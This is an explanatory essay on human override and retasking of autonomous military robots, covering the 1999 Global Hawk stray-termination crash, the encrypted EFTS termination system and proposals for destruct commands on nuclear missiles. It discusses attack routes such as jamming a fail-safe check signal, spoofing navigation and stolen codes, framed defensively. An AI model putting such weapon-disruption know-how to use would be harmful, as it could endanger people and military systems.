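# Human override and dynamic repurposing of military robots under attack

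## Overrides, repurposing and the two ways an override can fail

An autonomous military robot is a vehicle or weapon that carries out at least part of its mission without a person continuously steering it. It may fly, float or drive, and it may or may not be armed. Examples include a surveillance drone that follows a stored route and a loitering munition, which circles over an area until its sensors pick out a target and then dives on it. Nearly every such robot has an operator, who sets its task, watches its reports and can intervene. A link, usually a radio channel (sometimes via satellite), carries commands to the robot and sends pictures, position and status back to the operator.

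An override is any control that lets a person stop, take over or redirect a system that is acting on its own. Dynamic repurposing means giving a system a new task or role during or between missions, by command, software or changed equipment. Armed forces want both largely because plans change, vehicles get lost and software goes wrong, and someone has to be able to restore useful, controlled behaviour. But the channel that lets a robot accept new instructions mid-mission can also be used by an enemy or intruder, or be triggered by accident. Designers therefore have to let the right people recover control without giving it to anyone else.

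Autonomy here is a matter of degree. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) prefers the phrase "systems with autonomous capabilities" for that reason, and Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Grand Challenges in Resilience*, use "autonomous" for systems at varying levels of autonomy that still involve people, such as a team of delivery drones that humans task and restock. (Lawyers and diplomats draw the line around autonomous weapons differently, for purposes of their own.)

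How the person takes part matters more for control. Under approval, with a human "in the loop", the machine proposes an action and waits for consent. Under a veto, with a human "on the loop", the machine acts unless the supervisor stops it. One person can supervise far more machines with a veto, because approving each step takes time and attention. If an enemy blocks the radio link, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire and is effectively disarmed, while a weapon under veto keeps operating without supervision.

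Military conditions push designers towards the veto, or towards no human role at all. Bagchi and colleagues describe a rescue in a contested city where communications links are "unreliable at best, or denied at worst". *Self-Governance in Trusted Autonomous Systems*, a project summary from the Defence Innovation Network, an Australian research network, concludes, as many engineers do, that the platform has to compensate with more self-governance when an enemy denies the datalink.

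### Three kinds of override

A stop command can only end the action, by aborting the attack, deactivating the machine or terminating the flight. On a missile range, a safety officer can send one to a test vehicle that strays off course.

A takeover command gives the sender direct control of the robot. For example, a pilot at a ground station can use one to take a drone off its stored route and fly it by hand around bad weather.

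A retask command leaves the system autonomous but changes its goal, target or area. For example, an operator can retask a surveillance drone by sending it new waypoints, so that it leaves one road and watches another. Retasking is the simplest form of dynamic repurposing, though a ground crew can also repurpose a vehicle between missions by loading new software or fitting a different sensor.

Stopping, retasking and taking over a machine make different demands on the link. A stop command is one short message that has to arrive once. A retask command is longer, but the machine can work alone after receiving it. Takeover needs a fast two-way connection for as long as the person is flying, so a poor link disrupts it most.

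They also give very different powers to an attacker who manages to send them. A false stop command ends the mission and may destroy the vehicle, and if the vehicle is an aircraft, it may also destroy whatever it falls on. A false takeover command gives the attacker control of a working machine, possibly an armed one. Retasking falls somewhere between the two. The robot keeps operating as its designers intended but against the wrong place, and its operator may not notice anything odd for some time.

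### Recoverability, agility and where repurposing fits

Recoverability is the ability to return to useful, controlled operation after damage or compromise. Agility is the ability of a force or system to change its behavior quickly enough when circumstances change. Two related computer security frameworks treat both as parts of trustworthiness, a larger quality that engineers might score.

The earlier one, TRAM, appears to go back to *Metrics and measurement of trustworthy systems* (2016), a short paper by Cho, Hurley and Xu for a military communications conference. According to *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (DiLuoffo and Michalson, 2021), TRAM represents the trustworthiness of a system by four values: the degree of threat, perceived trust, resilience and agility, with metrics that run from 0 to 1. Resilience includes recoverability, fault tolerance (continuing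 to work despite a fault) and reconfigurability. Agility has a single element, service-level agreements, which are commitments about what a service will deliver and how well. A requirement that a drone unit can move its watch to a new valley within ten minutes would fall under agility.

*STRAM* (Cho, Xu and colleagues, 2019) treats security as a separate attribute, alongside trust, resilience and agility. The four form a hierarchy, with submetrics under each. Cho, Xu and colleagues also propose including the results of vulnerability assessment, risk assessment and red teaming, in which friendly experts attack the system to find its weak points.

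Xu (2021), who helped develop both frameworks, defines the terms more plainly in the talk *SARR*. Agility is how fast a defender reacts to changes, for instance in detecting and responding to an attack. Resilience is how well a system recovers after an attacker has broken its security properties. Measures of recovery usually start with time. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025), for example, measures recoverability by how long a system takes to recover after its performance drops.

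Speed alone is not enough to judge a weapon's recovery. A drone that returns to stable flight within seconds but is under an intruder's control has not recovered in the sense that matters here. Finishing the task does not prove that recovery was easy, either. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measured recovery separately from task success in AI agents that act through a body, and found that disturbances raised the average recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3 on its scale. Its resilience measures could not be reduced to success, safety or completion.

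Repurposing can serve either recoverability or agility, depending on why somebody does it. If one drone of four goes down and the commander spreads the other three to cover its sector, the purpose is recoverability. Diverting one of four healthy drones to a more urgent task serves agility. *The Need to Reconcile Concepts that Characterize Systems Withstanding Threats* (2019), which compares nine such terms, supports this distinction by defining adaptability as internal change after a disruptive event and agility as quick response to both challenges and opportunities. Robot teams have an advantage here. *Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021) surveys teams that overcome adversity through complementary, diverse or redundant members, often by reconfiguring them to supply an ability the system did not have at the start.

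Agility can also lower resilience by introducing new risks and vulnerabilities, according to one writer cited in *Vulnerability Management for an Enterprise Resource Planning System* (2012), which is about business software. The same concern applies to robots, since someone could forge any command that quickly gives a vehicle a new job.

The frameworks help engineers examine such trade-offs by giving them a common vocabulary and a list of things to check, but the measurements are weaker. DiLuoffo and Michalson complain that TRAM is presented as covering hardware and software without defining those assessments further, and that its diagrams offer no way to reason from evidence under uncertainty. They also warn that, for trust scores in general, an ad hoc choice of features or weights leaves even a detailed assessment "fundamentally qualitative". *Conceptualizing Trustworthiness and Trust in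 Communications* (2024) adds that many of the characteristics lack sound metrics, and that the level of trustworthiness depends on what a given user expects. Xu called the current understanding of agility and resilience metrics "superficial", and in an interview with Daly (2022), in *Learn How Advances in Cybersecurity Metrics Research Moves Holistic Approach*, he distinguished what defenders need to measure from what they can measure.

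So a person still has to choose the weights. A commander who needs to shift drones every few minutes and a safety officer worried about a town under the flight path could look at the same scores and reasonably want different overrides.

### Missed and false activation

An override can fail in two opposite ways. A missed activation happens when someone needs the override but it does not work, comes too late or is not used. A false activation happens when an enemy, an intruder or an accident triggers the override and no authorised person intended it. An operator who deliberately stops a machine that was behaving correctly has also made a mistake, but this is not a false activation because the override did what the operator wanted.

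Jamming drowns out a radio signal so that the receiver cannot pick it up. It causes missed activations, and even partial jamming can do this by delaying a stop command until, say, two seconds after impact. Jamming also triggers the lost-link fallback, which is the machine's programmed response to losing contact with its operator.

Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. The signal may imitate an operator's command, which directly produces a false activation, or a navigation satellite's signal, which corrupts the machine's estimate of its position without changing its commands.

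The standard defence against forged commands is authentication, which checks that a command comes from someone entitled to give it. Authentication does not prevent jamming, and it can cause more missed activations if a genuine operator has the wrong key or the check takes too long. Xu points out that assuming an authenticated channel also means assuming that nobody has compromised the parties at either end. An intruder inside the control station can send commands that pass every check, however good the codes are.

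DiLuoffo and Michalson make a related criticism of ordinary computer security, which authenticates a process and then authorises it. Once the process passes, the system fulfils its request without examining the request itself. They propose that an autonomous robot assess an outside request internally before carrying it out. This could catch an absurd order sent with a stolen key. For a stop command the trade-off seems doubtful, because a machine that can reject a suspicious order to stop can also reject a genuine one, and the assessing software may itself be the part that has failed.

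A different approach is to make the controller much harder to attack than the system it controls. SERC (2023), a systems engineering research centre that works for the US Defense Department, describes a "Sentinel", a component that monitors a system and reconfigures it when necessary, and expects the Sentinel's functions to be "far more secure" than the system itself. The same standard makes sense for an override, because one with weaker protection than the robot gives an attacker an easier way in than the robot's own software. In a research problem on restoring trust in compromised systems, Defence Innovation Network (2020) called for including options for human input and considering ways to reduce the attack surface, meaning the number of places where an attacker can try to get in. These demands conflict, at least when the human input arrives by radio, because the radio link is another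 place to attack.

### When an override is worth having

The harm an override prevents can be weighed against the harm done by false activations. Let *m* be the chance per mission that someone must stop the system, *s* the chance that the override then works in time, and *H* the harm it prevents when it does. Let *a* be the chance per mission of a false activation and *K* the harm that results, in the same units as *H*.

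Without an override, the expected harm per mission is *m·H*. With one, it is *m·(1 − s)·H*, from the occasions when the override fails, plus *a·K*, from false activations. Subtract the second figure from the first and the saving is *m·s·H − a·K*. The override pays when

*m·s·H > a·K*.

The table works this through as an illustration. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | *m* | *s* | *H* | *a* | *K* | *m·s·H* | *a·K* | Does it pay? |
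|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command, clear link | 0.01 | 0.8 | 100 | 0.002 | 50 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Stop command, jammed link | 0.01 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.002 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.1 | No |
| Takeover command, clear link | 0.01 | 0.8 | 100 | 0.002 | 500 | 0.8 | 1.0 | No |

A value of 0.8 for *s* is less pessimistic than it may look, because the operator has to notice the trouble and decide in time, the signal has to arrive, and the machine has to obey. If each of these four steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, all four succeed about 81% of the time.

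If the other numbers in the first row stay fixed, the stop command is no longer worth having once *s* falls below 0.1. The jammer can cause this without forging any commands, and the risk of false activation stays the same. In the takeover case, the link works but *K* is too high, because an intruder with full control can do ten times the damage of one who can only stop the robot. The takeover command is worth having only if *K* is below 400. Alternatively, the designer could keep the command and use better authentication to reduce *a* from 0.002 to below 0.0016, provided that *s* does not fall as a result.

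The calculation compares having an override with having none, and it leaves out the cost of the equipment and the attention the operator must give it. It also uses averages, and a government may refuse to take some risks whatever the average outcome.

A more serious weakness of *m·s·H* is that an adversary is trying to change the numbers. Xu makes this objection to a familiar formula of the same type, which multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence to get risk. Engineers devised that formula for hazards and then borrowed it for cyberattacks, where it ignores time, dependence between the parts and failures that spread from one part to another.

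Dependence alone can reverse the answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nine missions in ten are quiet and one is contested. On quiet missions, *m* is 0.005, *s* is 0.88 and *a* is zero. On contested missions, the enemy tampers with the machine, jams the link and forges commands, so *m* is 0.055, *s* is 0.08 and *a* is 0.02. The averages over all missions are 0.01, 0.8 and 0.002, the same as in the table's first row. Yet the override's true benefit is 0.44 per mission, not 0.8, because it tends to fail when it is needed most. On contested missions, *m·s·H* is 0.44 and *a·K* is 1.0, so the force would be better off without the override. A success rate measured on a quiet test range is therefore the wrong *s* to use in the sum.

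Mireles, Ficke and colleagues (2019), in *Metrics Towards Measuring Cyber Agility*, observe that an intrusion detector's error rates may also change over time as its rules change. They propose measuring how long each side takes to respond to the other's latest move, and they tested this on recorded attacks against Snort, a widely used detector. According to Xu's summary of the results, Snort's defences kept up with attacks through timely updates, the attacks also evolved, and Snort was less agile against manual attacks than against automated ones. A military enemy who studies one particular override is more like the manual attacker.

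## The Global Hawk lost to a stray termination command, 1999

Friendly forces can also cause a false activation. On 29 March 1999, a US Air Force crew testing equipment in Nevada accidentally brought down a $45 million Global Hawk surveillance drone flying over California. The Air Force was developing the Global Hawk, a jet with a 116-foot wingspan, to fly for more than a day at up to 65,000 feet. The crew had sent a stop command, which the aircraft received through its flight termination system.

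### How a flight termination system works

A flight termination system ends the flight of a test vehicle that threatens to leave the area cleared for it. US ranges use such systems on missiles, rockets, target aircraft and drones under test (armed nuclear missiles carry none). The Range Commanders Council's *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study Phase I* (2002) describes the parts, and Tow (2011), in *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, shows how they connect:

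1. A range safety officer follows the vehicle's position and speed on a display. If it is about to cross a boundary, the officer uses a command panel to arm the system and then order termination.
2. An encoder turns each switch press into a coded signal.
3. A transmitter puts the code on a radio carrier, amplifies it, often to a kilowatt or more, and sends it to the vehicle.
4. A receiver on the vehicle, usually one of a pair, decodes the signal and checks it against the commands it is set to obey.
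5. The receiver's output passes through a safety device, which guards against accidental firing, and sets off the terminating action. On a rocket this is often an explosive charge. On a drone, the receiver may instead tell the flight controls to carry out a stored manoeuvre.

The Global Hawk took off from Edwards Air Force Base, a test centre in California that allowed one second from the button press to the destruct action.

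Engineers give the termination system its own receivers, radio link and power because a vehicle often strays when its guidance, engine or ordinary link has failed. A termination system that shared those parts could fail with them. The US standard for its components is a reliability of 0.999 with 95% confidence (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025, *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems*). But because the system is separate, the normal controls cannot check a termination command.

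Some vehicles also carry a fail-safe that ends the flight if a constant check signal from the ground disappears, a particularly drastic fallback for a lost link.

### What happened on 29 March

The Global Hawk crashed at 10:14 a.m. after about 20 minutes in the air, according to Baker's *Global Hawk UAV crashes at Edwards* (1999). The Air Force later said the aircraft was flying at 41,000 feet over the China Lake range when it received a test signal from Nellis Air Force Base (*Faulty signal caused Global Hawk crash*, Aviation Week).

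Thompson wrote in TIME that the pilot of an F-16 flying alongside would have seen the drone roll onto its back at 400 miles per hour and dive into the desert. The drone had first shut down its engine, erased classified data and set its flaps for a spiral, which suggests that the termination worked through the flight controls instead of an explosive. NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system (FTS)* (1999) reports that all the fuel left through the wingtips, so there was no fire, and that nobody was hurt.

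*Innovative Development* (Drezner and Leonard, 2002), a RAND study of the test programme, gives the fullest account of the Air Force's accident investigation. It quotes the investigation board's finding that the Nellis and Edwards ranges had not properly coordinated their frequencies. Officials at Nellis were preparing for the Global Hawk's first planned demonstration exercise and did not know that a Global Hawk was already flying over China Lake. When they tested the termination code, the aircraft "responded exactly as designed" and ended its flight.

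The override therefore worked correctly, but at the wrong time and on a command from the wrong people. The crash also destroyed the programme's only integrated sensor suite, which Drezner and Leonard consider a more important loss than the money. AP's *Test signal caused crash of spy aircraft* (1999) reports that test flights stopped for six weeks.

### Why the aircraft accepted the signal

Accounts differ on whose signal it was. Norris, reporting for Flight International before the board published its findings, relied on the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, which blamed an abort signal from a different remotely operated vehicle under test more than 250 km away. Later reports of the official investigation agree that the Nellis crew was preparing for Global Hawk flights. The official version deserves more weight. It also explains the accident better, because a crew preparing for Global Hawk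 flights would naturally test a Global Hawk's code, whereas another vehicle's code would have had to match it by coincidence or careless assignment.

It is less clear how the termination signal reached the aircraft. Norris reported that the aircraft was banking and briefly lost a carrier signal that kept the termination system from activating. An Air Force lawyer, Major Kevin Baron, told AP that the aircraft flew so high that it lost the signal from Edwards and picked up the next strongest, from Nellis. But according to Flight International's 2000 report on the investigation, no termination transmitter at Edwards was operating during the flight. The aircraft could not have lost a signal from Edwards if none was being sent, so at least one of these accounts is wrong or incomplete.

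The receivers used frequency modulation (FM), and an FM receiver locks on to the strongest signal. Ranges relied on this for protection, since an interfering signal had to overpower their own large transmitters. Norris puts the drone about 75 km from Edwards. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so if both ranges had been transmitting at equal power through similar antennas, the Edwards signal would have been about 11 times as strong as one from 250 km away. The receiver could have locked on to the Nellis signal only if Edwards was silent or something, perhaps the banked aircraft itself, blocked most of the Edwards signal.

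The Global Hawk's altitude put it within range of the test transmitter. As a rule of thumb, a ground transmitter can reach an aircraft *h* metres up at a distance of about 4.1√*h* kilometres over flat ground, or roughly 460 km for an aircraft at 41,000 feet (12,500 metres). At 250 km from Nellis, an aircraft below about 12,000 feet would have been under the radio horizon and out of the signal's reach.

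The Air Force's rules did not yet account for this. They required crews to avoid frequency conflicts only within a single training area, and Edwards and Nellis were in separate areas, Flight International explained. The flight, on a Monday, was a hurried repeat of a mission that the contractor, Ryan, had aborted three days earlier. The incident report found that Ryan had not followed the notification procedures for the revised mission. Some participants told Drezner and Leonard that Ryan had informed the right office at Edwards, but the person who normally coordinated frequencies was on leave. Under the rules, even a perfect notice to Edwards might not have reached Nellis. Baron believed that no one was to blame.

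Drezner and Leonard also point out that no human in the loop, on board or on the ground, could disregard the unintended command. A pilot hearing a termination order from a range in another state would presumably have ignored it. Onboard software that vetted commands might have ignored it too, but it would also risk rejecting a genuine termination order.

### Tone codes: "secure but not encrypted"

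The Air Force changed its frequency procedures and modified the Global Hawk's termination arrangements. This was a cheap fix for the immediate problem, but it depended on ranges telling each other what they were doing. In the Range Commanders Council study, Edwards was still concerned that transmitters at nearby ranges, including Nellis, could capture a vehicle's receiver, and thought high-altitude drones had increased the risk.

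*Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS) Flight Demonstration and Results* (Tow and Arce, 2008) reports that the Air Force's leaders also ordered an investigation into encrypting termination commands. NASA's inspector general pressed for work on the same problem, and the range commanders began their study in April 2000. In November 2001, while the study was under way, a Strategic Target System missile, a target rocket for missile-defence tests, was accidentally terminated. The paper lists this loss among the events that drove the new system but does not give its cause. The loss is weaker evidence for encryption than that of the Global Hawk, because an onboard fault, which encryption would not prevent, can also end a flight by accident.

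The standard command code, one of two main types that ranges used at the time, was a simple sequence of three audio tones drawn from a set of 20. The local safety office normally chose the combination, and the factory programmed it into the receiver. Crews could broadcast the tones before a flight to test the system. Norris's description of the Global Hawk's three tones fits this type of code.

The alternative, known as high alphabet, used a pattern of eleven characters made up of tones. The National Security Agency (NSA) assigned each pattern, and crews loaded it through special devices and never broadcast the operational commands before launch. Tow and Arce call this "secure but not encrypted". Its security depended on careful handling to keep the pattern secret, not on a cipher.

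The NSA reviewed high alphabet and the standard tones for the Range Commanders Council. It judged high alphabet adequate for the near future if crews followed the published rules, but considered the standard tones adequate only where no national security payload was involved. The rules appeared cumbersome and unmanageable in practice. The agency recommended a single new system that relied more on cryptography and less on procedure.

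### Choosing the new signal

The study team compared seven proposals, which differed mainly in how the radio signal would carry the command. Some kept using tones, including an enhanced high alphabet and a scheme using three tones out of 13. Others sent digital bits by shifting the carrier's frequency or phase, or spread the signal with a pseudorandom code.

The team dropped the phase-shifting and spread-spectrum methods because their receivers have to track the carrier's phase closely, which is difficult in a crowded band and on a fast vehicle whose motion shifts the frequency. The ranges' existing amplifiers would also have distorted some of these signals.

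That left a modified high alphabet and continuous phase frequency shift keying, which represents ones and zeros by small changes in frequency. The team simulated both against interference from sources such as radars and military position-reporting radios. It chose frequency shift keying, mostly because test equipment was available, range staff already knew the method from telemetry, and engineers could lengthen the message more easily. For security, the team chose Triple DES, a cipher that applies the Data Encryption Standard three times.

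The result was the Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS). The table lists the encrypted fields in the Range Commanders Council's 2002 proposal, with each field's purpose as Tow and Arce describe it.

| Field | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Check channel | 1 | Tests that the link is intact |
| Range | 16 | Identifies the range that sent the message |
| Transmitter | 4 | Identifies the transmitter on that range |
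| Vehicle | 20 | Identifies the receivers in a particular vehicle |
| Counter | 12 | Helps authenticate the command and prevent spoofing |
| Command | 6 | Carries the order, such as arm or terminate |
| User-defined | 5 | Left for each user's own purposes |

The fields add up to 64 bits, exactly one Triple DES block. Outside the encrypted part, the message has a pattern that helps the receiver find where the message starts, and extra bits for correcting errors caused by interference.

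Encryption alone would not stop someone from recording a genuine command and resending it, because the copy would decrypt correctly. The counter guards against this. In a typical scheme, the number rises with each message, and the receiver rejects any message whose number it has already passed. Each EFTS transmitter has its own counter.

### Would EFTS have saved the Global Hawk?

EFTS would probably have prevented the loss, but encryption alone might not have. The Nellis crew was authorised and was preparing to fly the same type of aircraft. If it had been given the right key and the vehicle number of the aircraft over China Lake, that aircraft could have decrypted the crew's test command. Separate keys for the two missions would have prevented this, as would a receiver set to obey only Edwards, since the message identifies its range. EFTS also has a dedicated test command, which gives a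 crew less reason to broadcast a live termination order.

Stolen keys, insiders and jamming remain problems, as they do with any authentication. If a vehicle's fail-safe is on, an enemy could trigger termination by jamming the check signal, without forging a command. EFTS includes commands to enable and disable the fail-safe, but the safety officer still has to choose between a vehicle that might fly on uncontrolled and one that an enemy can destroy by jamming.

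The new protection also adds ways for a genuine command to fail. The ground station needs a working Triple DES unit, and both ends need the right key. If their counters no longer match, the receiver may reject a genuine command. The command set includes a command to clear the counter. The NSA generates the operational keys, and staff load them with a special device. Tow and Arce also list the burdens of training staff and keeping the equipment in locked cabinets or controlled rooms. At NASA, headquarters had to approve the procedure for even a functional test of a receiver.

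The formula from the previous section shows how much of this is tolerable. Using the invented figures for a stop command on a clear link, suppose encryption cuts the chance of a false activation from 0.002 to 0.0001 per mission. The expected harm from false activations then falls from 0.1 to 0.005, a gain of 0.095. Each percentage point lost from the override's chance of working cancels 0.01 of that gain, so encryption is worth having as long as it lowers that chance by less than 9.5 points, from 80% to above 70.5%. A range that rarely faces stray or hostile signals has much less to gain, and a few forgotten keys could cancel the benefit.

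### Evidence that it works

On 16 October 2007, the team used an EFTS command to terminate an AMRAAM air-to-air missile in a live firing over the Gulf ranges in Florida. They had fitted the new receiver into the missile's existing test package and connected the new encoder to an operational transmitter site. Tow and Arce count the test as a success, and it showed that a genuine command could pass through the whole chain to a real missile. But one firing shows little about reliability, and it did not test whether the receiver would reject a stray command.

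By 2011, the system had been used in about 80 operations, half ground tests and half flight tests, without failing, according to Tow. Production equipment first flew in July 2010, on a drone called Global Observer. Before approving the system, engineers at NASA and Edwards had run it for 48 hours at a stretch, driven it around the base and tried every error they could think of.

Eighty operations without a failure are encouraging, but at 95% confidence the true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7%. Most of the 80 were also presumably flights that nobody needed to terminate. Demonstrating 0.999 reliability through trials alone would take about 3,000 in a row without a failure, so engineers have to rely heavily on tests of individual components.

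Adopting EFTS took longer than developing it. Tow and Arce listed nine ranges or groups of ranges with equipment purchases from 2007 to 2015. Defense Daily's *Air Force Pursues Western Range Command Destruct Modernization Effort* described a later plan to introduce EFTS on the Western Range by 2020. At the time of that plan, national security launches still used high alphabet codes.

By then Triple DES was itself getting old. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology disallowed it for new encryption after 2023, although the NSA sets its own rules for national security systems. The usual successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, encrypts 128-bit blocks instead of 64-bit ones. Switching to it would mean changing the ground equipment and the receivers, and probably how the message fits into blocks.

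### Termination without a radio command

An autonomous flight termination system removes the command link. The vehicle carries the safety rules and uses them to determine when to end the flight. NASA flew an early test version on a sounding rocket from White Sands in April 2006. Agte and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that such systems are now standard on NASA and US Space Force launches but have not yet spread to the other services. Other US military tests still depend on line-of-sight radio, and Agte and colleagues complain that it needs a constant, high-quality tone.

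The system combines satellite navigation with inertial sensors, which track motion without outside signals, and often a barometric altimeter as a cross-check. Before the flight, planners set the boundaries the vehicle must stay within and load them with a digital signature so that the system can detect tampering. During the flight, software repeatedly compares the vehicle's position and motion with these boundaries and triggers termination if the vehicle breaks a rule. Duplicate processors and firing circuits are meant to prevent any single fault from destroying the vehicle, and the system arms itself only in defined phases of the flight.

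The main appeal for Agte and colleagues is at long range, because new weapons fly far beyond the horizon, where a ground transmitter cannot reach them. Relay aircraft are expensive to organise, and a signal sent through a geostationary satellite takes at least 240 milliseconds for the round trip, not counting processing.

The Nellis accident could not happen to a vehicle with no termination receiver, but an attacker or a mistake can still corrupt the data the system relies on. Wrong boundaries could make the system destroy a healthy vehicle or let a dangerous one continue. Spoofed satellite navigation could do the same if the inertial sensors and altimeter fail to expose it. The vehicle also no longer has a full human override, because nobody can stop it for a reason the planners did not foresee.

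This suits a rocket, whose safe corridor is known before launch, better than a drone that its operator may want to send somewhere new. Agte and colleagues say that crews can make limited changes to the boundaries during a flight, with extra verification and the range's explicit approval. That restores some flexibility, but the vehicle must then once again accept outside instructions about when to destroy itself.

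## Why nuclear missiles have no destruct command after launch

The long-range ballistic missile is the clearest example of a weapon whose owners have chosen not to include an override. Its engines burn for about five minutes, then it coasts towards its target on a path that nobody can change. A missile fired from the continental United States would take about half an hour to reach Russia. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) contrasts missiles with bombers, which commanders can call back.

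A destruct command is technically feasible. The Trident, a submarine-launched missile, carries a termination system on test flights, as The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves* describes, but armed missiles do not. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, by the University of Pennsylvania physicist Sherman Frankel (1990), makes the most detailed case for including one.

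### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never otherwise, a requirement that specialists call "always/never". The US Department of Defense treats the first half as reliability, which it requires in expected wartime conditions, and the second as safety, which it requires both in those conditions and in accidents such as a plane crash. The two halves conflict because any device that can prevent a wrongful detonation might also prevent an ordered one.

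Locks that work before launch meet part of the requirement. A permissive action link (PAL) keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains. A thief or disobedient officer without the code therefore cannot use the weapon. The United States began fitting PALs to its weapons overseas in the 1960s, when it already had about 20,000 nuclear weapons. Thousands of weapons on US naval vessels still had no PALs in 1990, according to Frankel, and the Navy relied on crew procedures instead.

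A PAL reduces reliability very little as long as orders get through. *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020) describes a launch order as containing both the codes that authenticate it and the codes that unlock the weapons, so a crew that receives a valid order can also unlock them. If a code fails, the crew still has the weapon and may have time to try again.

Blair also argues that the US command system exists to enable a quick launch, not to block one. The Arms Control Association says almost the opposite, that Air Force safeguards make a launch far easier to inhibit than to enable. Both can be right, because the safeguards restrain people who have no order from the president, whereas Blair describes what happens once the president has given one.

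A missile's locks are already open by the time it launches, so they can prevent only some accidents. *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Mosher, 2004), a briefing by a RAND analyst, sorts accidental and unauthorised launches into three types. The table compares how a lock and a destruct command would apply to each type.

| Type of launch | Lock before launch | Destruct command after launch |
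|---|---|---|
| A rogue commander or terrorist fires without authority | Works unless they have the code | Works if someone notices in time and the receiver is intact |
| A training accident or malfunction fires the missile | Works if the lock is still closed | Works if someone notices in time |
| Leaders order a launch because of a false warning | No help, since the order carries the code | Works if they discover the mistake in time |

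The last row is the best argument for a destruct command, because no lock can protect against a mistake by the people who hold the codes.

### A destruct command for armed missiles

Frankel called his device a destructive action link. Satellites, radars or sensors near the silos would detect a launch and alert a control centre. Cruise missiles are too cool for infrared satellites to spot, so each would carry a small transmitter to signal its launch, after a delay to hide where it came from. Only people entitled to order a launch could order a missile's destruction. At lower levels, separate groups would handle launch and destruction, so a rogue launch crew could not also block the destruct command.

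The centre would send the destruct code by satellite. Frankel calculated that broadcasting 50 different 32-bit codes six times within ten minutes, with long pauses between messages, would take 160 bits per second and at most 12 watts. A real accident might need more codes. Garwin (1991), a physicist who advised the US government on weapons, thought an unauthorised launch was as likely to involve all of a submarine's missiles as a single one, and imagined ten Soviet missiles carrying ten warheads each. A hundred codes would double the maximum power to 24 watts, which is still modest.

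Choosing how to disable the missile was harder. Disarming the warhead would be cheapest, but the country in the missile's path could not tell that it was harmless and might retaliate. Explosives like those on test missiles could destroy it during the first five minutes of flight, but officials might need longer to detect the launch and confirm that it was unauthorised.

Frankel therefore wanted the option to destroy the warhead in space, around the middle of its flight. The threatened country would receive the warhead's position and path and could watch the explosion. A conventional explosion would show up on radar, but a dishonest owner could fake one. A very small nuclear detonation would be more convincing because it emits X-rays that satellites can detect. A cruise missile could instead turn towards an empty ocean, so its override would be a retask command.

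The superpowers had already promised something close to this in their 1971 Accidents Agreement, which requires a country whose weapon is involved in such an incident to immediately "make every effort" to render it harmless or destroy it. Frankel thought it remarkable that the United States had then deployed no means of doing so in flight. If the duty covers only the means a country already has, as a government could argue, it requires almost nothing once a missile is in the air.

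### What the military feared

Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, refused to put destruct mechanisms on operational missiles because it feared that the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in mid-flight. This account comes from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, quoted in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024). Schlosser also quotes General Thomas Power, an early head of SAC, who warned that a recall or self-destruct device would let enemy agents "dud" the weapon.

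Power's remark is good evidence of how one commander thought, but it is not an official analysis. Frankel searched Air Force and contractor archives, spoke to Pentagon programme managers and asked former officials, including the defence secretaries Robert McNamara and Harold Brown, but found no official study of post-launch control. He could have missed a secret study, or SAC may never have needed one because its commanders thought the answer obvious.

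Nuclear-armed bombers are a partial parallel. Under a system called Positive Control, which President Eisenhower approved in 1958, they could fly to "failsafe" points near Soviet territory and wait there for an order to attack or go home, according to the National Security Archive. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, says in theAnalysis.news' *Once Fired, There's No Calling a Nuke Back* that commanders had no authenticated way to stop the bombers after ordering them to attack. Like Power, he says this was because the Russians might learn the stop code, but he cites the films and fiction of the time for that reason, so his account is better evidence that no stop order existed than of why.

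Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that a destruct device would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable. They disliked permissive action links (PALs) even more. A destruct command at least leaves a captain free to fire, although someone else can reverse the decision afterwards.

Dud weapons would weaken deterrence, an inference that follows easily from Power's warning. A nuclear force deters an attack only if the attacker expects retaliation to arrive. Ordinary faults disable only scattered missiles, so an attacker must still expect most of the force to get through. Stolen destruct codes could stop hundreds of missiles at once, and the country that launched them might not learn of the theft until they began to explode. An enemy that wrongly believed it held the codes might also be tempted to risk an attack in a crisis. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser,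 told Frankel that a president would want to hear that there was no risk at all.

### Keeping the codes from an enemy

Guessing was the easiest danger to deal with. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, and Frankel would have limited the receiver to a few attempts. Even with 100 attempts, an enemy would have only about a one in 43 million chance of guessing the code. Interception was also manageable, because crews would replace the codes from time to time and send each new one encrypted with a random key used only once, so an eavesdropper would learn nothing.

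Spies were a more serious problem. A spy at one missile field could steal the codes for only a small part of the force, but higher levels of the chain of command hold more codes. Frankel proposed storing groups of codes at separate, well-protected sites. He also suggested splitting each code between sites so that a thief would have to rob several. If any three of five pieces were enough to rebuild a code, for example, losing two sites would not block a genuine command.

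Giving each warhead its own code limits the damage from a lucky guess, though it does not reduce the average loss from guessing. If 1,000 warheads each allow 100 guesses, the enemy will stop about 0.00002 warheads on average, whether or not the warheads share a code. But a lucky guess stops one warhead if the codes differ and all 1,000 if they are the same. Deterrence depends on that worst case. The difference is even greater if the enemy steals a code, because theft does not depend on luck.

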